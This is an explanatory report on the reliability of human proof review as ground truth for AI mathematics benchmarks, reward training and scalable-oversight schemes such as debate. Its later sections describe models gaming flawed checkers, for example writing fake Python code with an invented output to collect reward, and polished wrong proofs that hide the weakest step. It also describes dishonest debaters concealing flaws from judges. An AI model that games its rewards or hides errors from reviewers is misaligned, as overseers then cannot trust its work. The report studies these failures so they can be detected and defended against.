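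Several groups are building tools that could do the auditing. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that reviews a paper in ordinary language, proposes repairs and then formalizes every statement in Lean. Its developers have tried it on three of their own papers and intend it for use before submission or after publication. When a statement is ambiguous, the system prompts the author to clarify it, which should reduce false alarms. In a study of referees, though, the prompt might lead the author to fix an error before any referee saw it.

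The same thing is already happening without a study. If authors check their papers with AI before submitting them, as Gehrunger suspects, referees will see fewer of the errors AI can find, and the remaining errors may be harder to catch than those they used to see. A journal that has kept its old submissions and reports could avoid this problem by auditing papers from before 2023, when neither authors nor referees had such help.

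## Human sign-off as ground truth for AI mathematics

When a referee approves a flawed proof, the mistake affects one paper and the people who rely on it. In AI development, an expert might write the answer key for a test, grade a whole proof or mark each of its steps, and developers then use that judgement to score or train many models. A mistake in the judgement affects all of those models.

### Answer keys

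The simplest tests compare a model's final answer with one that an expert supplied. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, which is often a whole number.

In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI at first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had a fatally ambiguous statement or a mistake in the answer key or the program that checked answers. The estimate was far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12. Errors were no more common in the hardest problems (19 of 50, or 38%) than in the others (128 of 300, or 43%).

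Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called these errors "small but critical" and reported that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. A wrong key marks down every model that finds the right answer, so the errors had little effect on comparisons between models, but they misled people about how close models were to solving the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts. Some of the other 30% may have looked too hard only because the key was wrong.

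It is hard to say how much the corrections raised scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of problems after the update, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the corrections because these are different models.

Like referees, the mathematicians who vetted FrontierMath were specialists checking other specialists' work. But a published proof can go unread for decades, whereas an answer key is tested again whenever a strong model gives a different answer. The incentives also differ. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set. A company in that position has good reason to report an error in the key that lowers its model's score, but less reason to report one that raises it. GPT-5.4 Pro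 did not score significantly better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others.

Auditors can make it harder for a reviewer to simply agree with the reference solution. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts had to outline their own approach to a problem before reading its solution, and then repaired the problem or discarded it. This precaution is sensible because Weber's mathematicians often accepted a doubtful step after finding an informal reason to believe it. Each problem still had only one reviewer, as most journal papers do. The auditors concluded that the existing evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the leading physics benchmarks.

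Another option is to have Lean check the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems that a model can solve only by submitting a Lean proof or disproof. People still have to approve the formal statements. Fifty came from FormalConjectures, the collection that has needed about one fix for every seven statements. AI wrote the other 18, and in September Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to review them.

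### Expert grading at First Proof

A written proof can't be graded with an answer key, so someone has to read it. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. The organizers did no formal grading for the first batch, in February 2026, and soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that, for some problems, it had used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts to submit.

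Several teams then recruited their own graders, and the result could depend on how they combined the verdicts. Five of seven experts passed the solution that Google's Aletheia system gave to one problem, so by majority vote the problem counts as solved. But *RMA* (2026), which describes another AI system for research mathematics, counts a first-batch solution as correct only if every expert passes it, and as inconclusive if they disagree. Under that rule, Aletheia's solution would be inconclusive.

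The second batch was much closer to journal refereeing. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to grade the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees chose among four recommendations, and an editorial board turned their reports into one verdict per solution.

| Verdict | What it means | Solutions |
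|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations or writing | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy may not be salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system solved six of the ten problems.

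When a proof contained an error or gap, the referees had to decide whether it needed minor or major revisions. The organizers told them to choose minor only if they were so sure a competent mathematician could fix the problem that nobody would need to check the correction. By that standard, Tao's n = 3 error would probably be minor, while the gap in the Kepler proof, which took thirteen pages to fill, would be major. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the threshold as "somewhat murky" and reported that some answers fell right on it, so graders can reasonably disagree about such cases.

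The same article contrasts the two days the graders spent together with the half a year or more that a typical proof spends in review, but most of that half year is waiting. The mathematicians in Greiffenhagen's study typically took eight to ten hours to referee a paper. At First Proof, 30 people wrote two or three reports on each of 39 solutions, so each person wrote about three reports and had perhaps five hours for each. Solutions were limited to 12 pages, so the graders probably had more time per page than many journal referees spend.

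Their verdicts also focused more narrowly on correctness than a journal referee's. First Proof asked about novelty and exposition too, but told its referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however badly written.

Journal referees usually know the author's name, but these referees didn't know which system had written a solution, so they couldn't rely on its reputation as Voevodsky's readers had relied on his. They knew that every solution came from an AI system, though, and this may have made them stricter, as some of Weber's mathematicians were with students' proofs.

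First Proof gave each referee modest research funding, while journal referees are usually unpaid. AI companies provided part of the project's money through unrestricted donations. One of them was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the four systems. The organizers did not use these donations to pay the editors. They also published every referee report, so anyone can check the reports for bias or carelessness, which is rarely possible with a journal.

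### What the graders caught

The referees caught some errors that a less expert reader could easily have missed. Problem 5 asked whether a particular equation with random noise can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT presented its solution as complete, but it used a known result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

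Other errors were cruder. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. All three referees noticed the false citation.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that in these failures the AI systems tended to write out the routine parts of an argument in great detail and then skip over the hardest step, sometimes saying only that it followed from "standard arguments". This should help human graders, because referees check the hard steps most closely. But the pattern comes from the referees' own reports, so it could also mean that they found errors mainly where they looked. A mistake in a tedious calculation would not appear in the reports if every referee missed it.

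Some solutions that passed were hard to read. One referee rated a solution to problem 6 "essentially flawless" but warned that its technical arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The other two referees also found it correct. But First Proof had no formal check to compare with these verdicts, so its results don't give a false acceptance rate.

Even so, other researchers have used the verdicts as ground truth for testing AI proof checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excludes the weakest of the four systems, which reduces the set to 29 solutions. It then keeps only those that every referee called flawless, or that every referee sent back for major revisions or worse. This leaves three flawless proofs and 13 flawed ones. The flawed proofs are all the solutions from the remaining three systems that the editors failed, so the referees agreed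 on every failure. The other 13 solutions, which were dropped, had all passed, usually with minor revisions.

Dropping the unclear cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real grading, because a checker is never tested on the proofs people were least sure about. The list of 24 errors also came from the referees' reports, so a checker that found a real error the referees had missed would get no credit for it.

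In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, a wrong proof could now lose marks, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this makes the burden of reading a bad proof part of the score. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system would gain on average from submitting only if its proof was more likely than not to be right. Journals have no such penalty, although an author who keeps sending in bad papers may lose the referees' trust.

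According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. Another system, Siege, submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. We can't compare these scores directly with those from the second batch, because both the problems and the marking scheme had changed. The authors also tried their own system on the ten problems, but had a language model compare its results with the published answers. They acknowledge that this was not a review of the proofs. Comparing answers this way is much cheaper than hiring referees, but it would pass a bad argument that ended in the right statement.

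### Published errors as test data

Researchers can also build a test from known mistakes. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* with SPOT, a dataset of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. They collected reports from withdrawn arXiv papers, using the authors' explanations, and from PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published work. They kept an error only if the paper's own author had admitted it, and then two groups of people checked the entries. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs. Authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

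SPOT's labels therefore depend on an author admitting a mistake rather than a referee approving a proof. An admission is strong evidence, since authors have little reason to admit to mistakes they didn't make. But the dataset leaves out any error that nobody noticed or whose author never replied, and in Eberl's experience authors often don't reply. It therefore probably overrepresents errors that are easy to see or hard for an author to deny.

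In the first results, from 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the mistakes it reported were on the list. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found about 63% of the errors at least once in four attempts. Models have since improved so much that these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

The scoring behind the 6% figure was also harsher than it looks. Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete, so any other mistake a model reported counted as a false alarm, even if it was real. They looked at some examples and thought that real but unlisted errors were very unlikely, but the audits of published papers suggest otherwise. When Bianchi and colleagues had people check the mistakes GPT-5 reported in AI papers, 83% were real. GPT-5 is a better model and the papers were different, which explains part of the gap,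 but part must come from checking each report instead of comparing it with a list.

### A second look at approved proofs

The best evidence on how often expert graders pass bad proofs comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study designed to test an AI filter. (This Stanford group is separate from the one that formalized parts of the classification of finite simple groups.) The study used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions by AI systems to 79 difficult competition-style problems. Mathematicians with PhD-level training had labelled all 1,860 steps in these solutions as right or wrong. A solution counts as valid only if every step is right, which made 42 valid and 158 invalid.

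The Stanford researchers then re-examined all 200 and found that five of the 42 solutions judged valid were wrong. A human expert independently confirmed all five corrections.

One of the five solutions was for a problem about a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that the smaller rectangles must be parallel strips, because if a vertical cut ended inside the large rectangle, three small ones would have a corner at that point. This fails for a square cut in half horizontally, with only the bottom half then cut vertically. The vertical cut ends in the middle of the square, where the two bottom pieces have a corner but the top piece doesn't, because the point is in the middle of its lower side. No three pieces share a corner, yet they aren't parallel strips. The rest of the solution depended on the strips, so this was a broken proof. Of the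 other four solutions, one cited a theorem that doesn't exist and another left out half of the argument.

Unlike the audits of published papers, Hard2Verify includes the rejected solutions, so we can calculate both rates:

| Question | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the flawed solutions did the experts pass? | 5 of 163 | 3% | 1–7% |
| What share of the solutions they passed were flawed? | 5 of 42 | 12% | 5–25% |

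The experts detected about 97% of the flawed solutions. But there were more than four times as many flawed solutions as correct ones, so roughly one in eight of the solutions they approved was wrong. Anyone who uses the approved solutions as ground truth has to account for that error rate, even though the detection rate is high.

The true rates may be higher, since the second check could have missed errors too. Journal referees would probably do worse than 97%. The Hard2Verify experts had to give a verdict on every step, which few journals ask for, and competition solutions are much shorter than research papers. But referees usually see a larger share of correct proofs, which helps reduce the number of wrong proofs that get published.

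### How a label becomes a reward

Human labels used in training usually mark either a whole solution or each of its steps as right or wrong. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step seven, a label on the whole solution records only that the proof failed, while step labels also show that the first six steps were correct. People can't grade the huge number of solutions a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to predict the human labels. The first model then gets a higher reward for solutions the second model rates as correct.

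Nie, Ye and colleagues give a detailed example of training with labels. They wanted a model to judge whether a proposed objection to a proof was serious. For each of 1,687 objections they had a label, and the model tried each one eight times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't. They then compared each reward r with the others in its group of eight:

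advantage = (r − average reward) / spread of the rewards

The spread here is the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts matched the label, the average reward is 0.25 and the spread is about 0.43. The two successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the two successful ones and less likely to produce ones like the other six. If all eight get the same reward, nothing changes.

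This calculation doesn't test whether the labels are right. For 903 of the objections, the label was "not serious" only because people had accepted the solution as correct. Most of these came from solutions to the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. If one of those solutions had a real flaw, training would penalize the model for finding it. The other 784 labels depended less on one person's approval of a proof, but they still relied on reference answers that people had supplied. The researchers ran an AI judge five times with the reference answer and kept an objection only if the judge found it serious in at least three runs.

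Training a model on human graders' approval also rewards persuasiveness, because a wrong proof that convinces the grader gets the same reward as a correct one. Citing a nonexistent theorem or calling the hardest step standard could well persuade a hurried grader. The First Proof solutions did both, but that doesn't prove that training on approval was the cause. The models may have learned to write like mathematicians, who also omit steps and call things standard.

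A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, including published mathematics. This text isn't graded for correctness, so training rewards the model equally for predicting a false theorem and a true one. For example, a model trained on the paper with the false formula for 2/ζ(s) would learn to reproduce that formula, unless other text contradicted it. A journal referee's mistake can therefore reach a model even if no AI developer asked an expert for a label. It is unclear how much this matters, since most errors, unlike most famous results, don't appear in many places.

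### One-sided verification

AI systems can now write far more proofs than experts can read, so Nie, Ye and colleagues looked for a way to filter out bad proofs before a person sees them. They assume that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, which makes rejecting one a serious loss. Their filter may reject only a small share of correct solutions, such as 5%, and within that limit it should reject as many flawed ones as possible. They call this one-sided verification because it sets a limit only on wrong rejections. Experts make the final decision on the solutions that pass.

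The amount of reading this saves depends on three numbers. Let p be the base rate, D the filter's detection rate, and R the share of correct solutions it wrongly rejects. For each correct solution that gets through, the experts have to read, on average,

1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) / (p(1 − R))

solutions. Suppose 5% of the solutions are correct and the filter rejects 5% of those. If it catches 36% of the flawed solutions, the experts read about 14 solutions for each correct one they find. If it catches 58%, they read about nine.

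The obvious filter is to ask a model several times whether a solution is correct and count the votes, but this stops improving after a few dozen votes. The researchers' method, OSVerify, assumes that checking a particular objection is easier than deciding whether a whole proof is right. One model reads the full solution, then focuses on each half and each quarter of it, and lists possible errors. Another model judges each objection 16 times as false, minor or serious. The filter rejects the solution if the number of "serious" votes for any objection reaches a chosen threshold.

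In this respect the method resembles Katz's refereeing of Wiles's proof, which also went question by question.

The researchers tested the filter on three sets of already labeled solutions. They used fairly weak models to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows how many flawed solutions each filter rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones.

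| Test set | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 58 | 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof | 59 | 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify would leave experts with 46% fewer flawed solutions to read than voting would, or 57% fewer after the training described above. The gain was smaller on research problems, where the trained filter still let through more than a third of the flawed solutions.

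These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. There were also few correct solutions. The First Proof set had only 35, so a 5% limit allows just one wrong rejection, and a single unusual proof could change the result.

They also tried a fairer method that comes with a statistical guarantee. They ran the filter on 100 correct Putnam solutions that were not in the test and set the threshold at the second-highest score. The filter then rejects only solutions that score higher than that. Suppose this threshold were too strict and would reject more than 5% of correct solutions in general. Then the chance that no more than one of the 100 scored above it would be at most

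0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 3.7%

The researchers allowed a 10% chance of setting the threshold wrongly. This choice stayed within that limit, but using the third-highest score would have raised the chance to about 12%. With the chosen threshold, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed Putnam solutions and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected none, because some correct solutions had received the maximum number of votes against them.

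The guarantee holds only if new solutions are similar to the 100 used to set the threshold, which may not be true when a filter built on competition problems is applied to research papers. It also assumes that the 100 are correct. At the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected a solution only when some objection was judged serious in all 16 votes. If two of the 100 had contained real flaws that were judged serious in all 16 votes, the threshold would have risen to the maximum and the filter would have rejected nothing. Official Putnam solutions are probably more reliable than the Hard2Verify labels, but even a few flawed ones can make the filter useless.

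The researchers also used OSVerify with much stronger models on current research. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held up after revision, as they usually had in the formalized papers. OSVerify also caught a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it.

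## How reviewer error distorts training and evaluation

The experts who labelled Hard2Verify caught nearly all the flawed solutions, but roughly one in eight of their approvals was wrong because so few solutions were sound. Generalizing this calculation shows how reviewers' mistakes affect the training and testing of AI systems. The examples below use assumed rates unless they name a source, because nobody has measured the real rates for referees.

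### How far to trust an approval

Let v be the base rate, f the false acceptance rate, and s the share of sound proofs that a reviewer passes. Of all submissions, a share vs is sound and gets through, and a share (1 − v)f is flawed and gets through. The chance that an approved proof is sound is therefore

vs / (vs + (1 − v)f)

In Hard2Verify, 18.5% of the solutions were sound (v). The experts approved all of the sound solutions (s = 100%) and about 3% of the unsound ones (f). The formula gives 88% as the share of approved solutions that were sound, which matches the actual count of 37 out of 42.

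Suppose a weaker reviewer passes 95% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones. If 70% of submissions are sound, an approved proof is sound 85% of the time. If only 20% are sound, this drops to 37%, although the reviewer is no less skilled. So a referee whose approvals are reliable for papers by good mathematicians may deserve much less trust when approving proofs from an AI system that is usually wrong. For their filter, OSVerify, Nie and colleagues calculate the reciprocal of this percentage, which is the average number of approved proofs someone has to read for each sound one. At 37%, that number is about 2.7.

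The false acceptance rate f can also rise if an AI system rewarded for approval learns which flaws its reviewer misses. If f rises to 90% while v stays at 20%, an approved proof is sound only 21% of the time, so approval is almost no evidence that the proof is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts this problem for AI-written safety research, because optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

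Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors as the system they check gets stronger, even if nobody trains that system against them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 AI checkers with 15 models that wrote solutions. The checkers caught a smaller share of the stronger models' errors, and those models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as self-contradictions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which an AI checker's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the writer improved.

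Suppose the weak writer in that case was right 20% of the time and the strong one 60%, and the checker passed 95% of correct solutions. Approval would then raise the chance that a solution was correct from 20% to 43% for the weak writer, but only from 60% to 63% for the strong one. The strong writer's approved solutions would still be more reliable, but almost entirely because that writer was better.

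### Adding reviewers

Requiring a second approval would help, but less so if the reviewers shared blind spots. Two independent reviewers with the assumed rates would both approve 90% of sound proofs but only 16% of flawed ones. If 20% of all proofs were sound, a proof that both approved would be sound 59% of the time. If the reviewers had exactly the same blind spots, the second would approve whatever the first had approved, and the figure would stay at 37%, the same as with one reviewer.

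Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one flawed proof in ten has a flaw that nobody in the field would notice, and each reviewer independently passes a third of the others. Each reviewer still passes 40% of flawed proofs overall, but extra approvals help much less:

| Approvals required | Independent reviewers | Some shared blind spots | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
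| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 59% | 53% | 37% |
| 5 | 95% | 65% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% | 37% |

When reviewers share some blind spots, requiring ten approvals is worse than requiring five, because each extra reviewer wrongly rejects another 5% of the remaining sound proofs, while the proofs with unnoticeable flaws all get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models AI checkers this way, giving each wrong answer its own false acceptance rate. It concludes that these rates have to be measured on the mistakes the system being checked actually makes, since a checker can be excellent at catching other errors and still miss those.

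Referees who rely on the same trusted lemma can all miss the same error in it. Four later results inherited the gap in the early polynomial test behind MIP\*=RE. Two referees for any of these results could both reasonably have accepted the test as established. Their agreement would be evidence that the new paper applied the test correctly, but not that the test was sound.

Nobody has measured how strongly referees' mistakes are correlated, but there are measurements for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges make mistakes with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

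k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same with another panel, whose ten judges were worth 3.5.

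People did better in Kohli's study. Ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But the study used ordinary annotators reading sentences. Referees in a small specialty have studied the same books and often know each other, so their mistakes may be more correlated. If two reviewers with the assumed rates had a correlation of 0.39 in their mistakes on flawed proofs, their joint approval would be right about 47% of the time, compared with 59% if their mistakes were independent.

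### Training on imperfect labels

Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 when a reviewer passes its proof and 0 otherwise. If a proof has a chance p of being sound, its expected reward is ps + (1 − p)f, or

f + (s − f)p

With the assumed rates this is 0.4 + 0.55p. A proof with a 90% chance of being sound earns 0.895 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.675. The reviewer's mistakes shrink the gap but keep the order, so training still favours the better proof. The order is kept whenever s is greater than f and both rates are the same for every proof.

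If f, the share of flawed proofs the reviewer passes, depends on style or topic, a proof that is less likely to be sound can earn a higher expected reward. Suppose the reviewer passes 20% of clumsily written flawed proofs and 80% of polished ones. A clumsy proof with a 60% chance of being sound then earns an expected reward of 0.65, while a polished one with a 30% chance earns about 0.85. Training on these labels would teach the model to write polished proofs even if they were usually wrong. Referees look less closely at routine-looking passages and at papers by authors they trust, which suggests that f does vary in this way.

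Theory explains why constant error rates do less harm. Subtracting the average reward, as Nie and colleagues did when training their filter, removes the f at the front of the formula and leaves s − f. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the share of wrong solutions, w, changes during such training:

dw/dt = −η · (s − f)/σ · w²(1 − w)²

Here η sets the learning speed and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except s − f is positive, so wrong solutions die out if s exceeds f and take over if f exceeds s. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing. According to this equation, as long as s exceeds f, errors slow training without changing where it ends.

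Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch at s = f. However, the predicted end point assumes unlimited training, and real training stops. In the same experiments, a model that scored 20.8 with clean rewards scored 16.0 when s − f was 0.3 and most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

### Errors a model can learn to use

A model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent errors but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to a checker and observing what two small models learned. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer.

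Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false acceptance rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. By then almost every attempt received the reward, so further training could do little to improve the models.

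The worst result came from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy was 64.3%, since a model can begin with "Certainly" and still work out the answer. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome, because training can collapse even when wrong acceptances are very rare at first.

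These checkers were programs. A person would soon notice that every answer contained fake code, but would find it much harder to notice that a model had learned to put its weakest step in a passage that looked routine. If the rewards come from a second model that predicts human verdicts, that model may also have simpler weaknesses than the people it imitates.

Wrong reference answers do more harm when they match mistakes the model itself tends to make. If the key gives 17 when the answer is 12, a model that gives any other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the reference answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers seldom matched a wrong reference. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy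 on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A standard correction for noisy labels failed even when they gave it the true error rates.

### Scoring against a flawed key

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A perfect solver then scores about 95%. A second solver gets 97% of the correctly keyed questions right and gives the key's wrong answers on the rest. It scores 0.95 × 97% + 5%, or about 97%, and beats the perfect solver although only 92% of its answers are correct.

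A model could agree with a wrong answer key if the model and the key's authors learned from the same source. For example, Bertram Huppert's textbook prints a wrong list of subgroups, and a model that had memorized the list would agree with an answer key based on it. Errors unrelated to the mistakes a particular model tends to make do less harm to a ranking, which may be why correcting FrontierMath's many errors left the order of models similar.

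Imperfect grading of written proofs also makes systems look more alike. If 80% of one system's proofs are sound and 60% of another's are, the assumed reviewer would pass 84% of the first system's proofs and 73% of the second's, so the 20-point gap would shrink to 11 points.

Tests of proof checkers have the opposite problem, because a checker is marked wrong when it finds an error the graders missed. On the original Hard2Verify labels, a perfect checker would reject 12% of the solutions labeled valid, well over the 5% limit that Nie and colleagues set for their filter.

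### Students of a weaker teacher

Some researchers hope that a capable model can learn more from flawed supervision than its supervisor knows. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors. The strong models often outperformed the weaker ones, but not models trained on correct labels.

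If a reviewer passes 95% of sound proofs and a random 40% of flawed ones, a model trained on enough of the reviewer's labels can learn which features go with the higher pass rate and judge proofs more accurately than the reviewer. But if the reviewer always passes proofs that skip a boundary case, as Tao's preprint did at n = 3, the model can't learn from those labels to reject them.

Later work supports this distinction. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes recent theory in which students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses the case where both the student's original training data and the teacher's labels are biased. Training on the labels then doesn't reliably lead to the right answer, and mixing them with the original data generally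 doesn't help. *Trust Functions* therefore proposes that the student learn when to trust its teacher. For proofs, the student would have to learn which approvals to doubt, and referees' approvals of routine-looking steps seem a sensible place to start.

### Debate and the missing flaw

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, leaves the human less to judge. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, narrowing the dispute until a person can judge what is left. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that for a circuit, a calculation built from simple logical operations, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ S + 3 bits of the debate, where S is the number of operations. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

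In the usual mathematical models, the judge's answers are ground truth and the attacker can find the flaw. In practice, the attacker can fail to find it even when everyone knows it exists. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but if it is the product of two huge primes, no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. The attacker then knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which.

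*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by asking the prover's opponent, the estimator, only for probabilities. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then can't find an estimate that is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the bad argument.

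An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the result, whereas a single bad step is enough to invalidate an ordinary proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that may never be stable, and suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

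Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, quantify the difference. In their protocol, the attacker can pick a claim to examine at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, without knowing where the flaw is. In the drug example, if a dishonest debater says that two thirds of the studies support the drug when most don't, at least a quarter of the studies listed as supporting it don't. One random choice therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If a proof has 100 necessary steps and one hidden mistake, the chance is 1%, and finding the mistake takes about as much work as reading the whole proof. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about how the human judges comes from asking them questions.

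This work also contains a small example of the problem it studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose in a footnote that a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Judging one step at a time

The formalization cases mostly support debate's assumption that a person can judge a narrow claim correctly. Two numbers are enough to refute Shchur's inequality, and Maniatis and colleagues accepted the counterexample to their theorem about the Higgs potential. AI judges also seem to do better on narrow questions. Nie and colleagues tested one model on judging whole First Proof solutions and on judging particular objections to them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on objections.

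There are exceptions. Experts still disagree about one corollary in Mochizuki's argument, and most of the mathematicians who accepted the calculus proof in the study by Inglis and colleagues still accepted it after hearing an objection. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeed, and concludes that the human evaluators probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

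The formalization evidence is hard to reconcile with the assumptions that someone will find the flaw and that reviewers' mistakes are random. For years nobody reported a problem with Shchur's inequality, although it was just as easy to check then as later. The mistakes also tended to occur in similar places, such as boundary cases, steps that authors called easy, and results quoted from earlier work. A debater could learn to hide a flaw in any of these places.

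Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for judges who make mistakes in unknown places. If people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, the attacker may choose any set of questions up to that share and rewrite the judge's answers to them. The defender can win only with an argument that survives these changes. An attacker could defeat an ordinary proof by rewriting the answer about one necessary step, so the defender would need something more robust, such as several independent proofs of the theorem.

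The rule depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer every dispute to one of those questions, and the judge would be wrong every time. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but still have to assume how often people get them wrong.

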